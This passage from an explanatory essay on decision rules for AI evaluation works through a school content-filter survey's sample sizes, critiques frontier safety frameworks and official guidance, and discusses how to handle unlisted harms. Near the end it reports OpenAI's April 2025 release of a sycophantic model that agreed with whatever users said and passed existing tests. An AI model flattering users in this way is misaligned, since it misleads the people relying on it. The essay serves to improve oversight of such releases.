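This is the second row of the table, so the schools should continue with the filter, enlarge the survey and investigate. The expected-loss example supports the same decision, unless the investigation lowers the chance that the filter works to below 25%.

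How much larger should the survey be? Suppose that the filter leaves the share at 6%, that the schools accept a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it non-inferior, and that they want an 80% chance of passing. The standard formula gives:

*pupils per wave = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.015² ≈ 3,100*

The first two numbers come from the bell curve and represent the 5% and the 80%. With 1,500 pupils per wave, a filter that changed nothing would have had only about a 53% chance of passing. The schools would have seen this if they had done the calculation when they chose the margin.

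Even 3,100 may be too few. If the schools require the whole 95% interval to lie below the margin, they need about 3,900. If similarities within schools make the intervals 50% wider, these figures more than double.

Nobody can enlarge the survey from before the filter, so questioning 3,100 pupils now and comparing them with the original 1,500 would raise the chance of passing only to 64%. The schools would do better to start again with two groups surveyed in the same weeks. In half of the schools, chosen at random, the filter would run in shadow mode for everything except replies about self-harm. With 3,100 pupils in each group, the survey would have enough statistical power.

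The rule sets a deadline because a supplier whose filter never clearly passes or fails could otherwise keep it running for years under a verdict of "continue and investigate". For the same reason, the rule should state what happens if the second survey is inconclusive. Given the trade-offs above, it would be reasonable to keep the filter for another year but stop describing it as proven.

### Company frameworks and official guidance

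Developers of the most advanced AI models publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Their basic design is an if-then rule: if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users' attempts to bypass them. Many used phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development, and most did not clearly commit to stop if their safeguards proved inadequate.

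These findings bear only indirectly on conflicts between indicators, but a company that hasn't said what counts as passing a single test is unlikely to have decided what to do when the results of two tests conflict. It will have the most discretion when the evidence is mixed, which is also when commercial pressure is most likely to affect how people interpret it.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks promise, so a company with careful unpublished rules would score badly. They also deliberately set a high standard. Companies have since revised their policies, and Anthropic, which scored highest, replaced its policy in February 2026. Some discretion may also be justified while the tests are immature, because a precise threshold on a poor test can do more harm than an honest judgement. But a company can keep that discretion and still say who will exercise it and what they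 must publish afterwards.

Official guidance on AI evaluation mostly doesn't cover how to decide when measures disagree. The UK government's guidance on AI interventions deals with estimating an effect, and NIST's ARIA programme sets no thresholds for its scores. An operator that follows both still has to write its own rule for what to do when log results improve but survey results get worse.

The FDA's advice is the most useful model, although it isn't legally binding. Under it, a company decides before the trial whether success means meeting all of the endpoints or any one of them, when it doesn't yet know which rule would favour its drug. The advice is less useful for unexpected side effects, because it doesn't cover safety analyses outside the planned tests.

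### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to fixed rules is that people can write them only for the harms they have thought of. If OpenAI had followed a strict rule in April 2025 based on its existing offline tests and user ratings, the sycophantic model would have passed. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in the frontier safety frameworks, none of which committed its company to a process for finding new categories of risk.

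The objection is valid for rules that admit only planned indicators. But OpenAI followed the proposed alternative, looking at everything and using judgement, and released the model despite its testers' unease. It had not agreed beforehand how much weight that unease should carry.

An operator can write that agreement without knowing what the testers will find. Suppose ten testers try a new model separately, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a model with nothing wrong with it. If one objection is enough to pause a launch, the company will pause 40% of its good launches. If two objections are needed, it will pause 9%. Suppose also that each tester has a 30% chance of noticing a real but subtle fault. At least two will notice it 85% of the time. The 5% and 30% are invented, and the results assume that the testers don't compare notes first, but a company that keeps records of past objections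 could estimate its own rates.

Such records are important because the GPT-4o case is a single, memorable one. Nobody publishes a post-mortem when testers have a bad feeling and the model turns out to be fine. If that happens often, a rule that lets testers block a launch outright would hold back many models that are fine, and staff would soon find ways round it. A short pause is easier to defend, and it gives someone time to try to turn the vague complaint into a specific one, such as "it agrees with whatever I say", and test for that.

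It should also take less unplanned evidence to stop a measure than to approve it. If the schools' survey fails and the supplier then finds that Year 9 pupils are happier, that justifies only another study, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one that looks happier by chance. But if a teacher discovers that the filter blocks a helpline number, the schools should act at once. This rule will sometimes delay a good measure, so where delay is dangerous, the operator should set a shorter limit on the pause.

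After each unexpected harm, the operator can add it to the next version of the rule, with the date and the reason, so that outsiders can tell whether the operator is learning from the harm or making excuses. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before a launch, but it will probably have no test for the next fault, so it will still need people who talk to the model and have the authority to delay its release.
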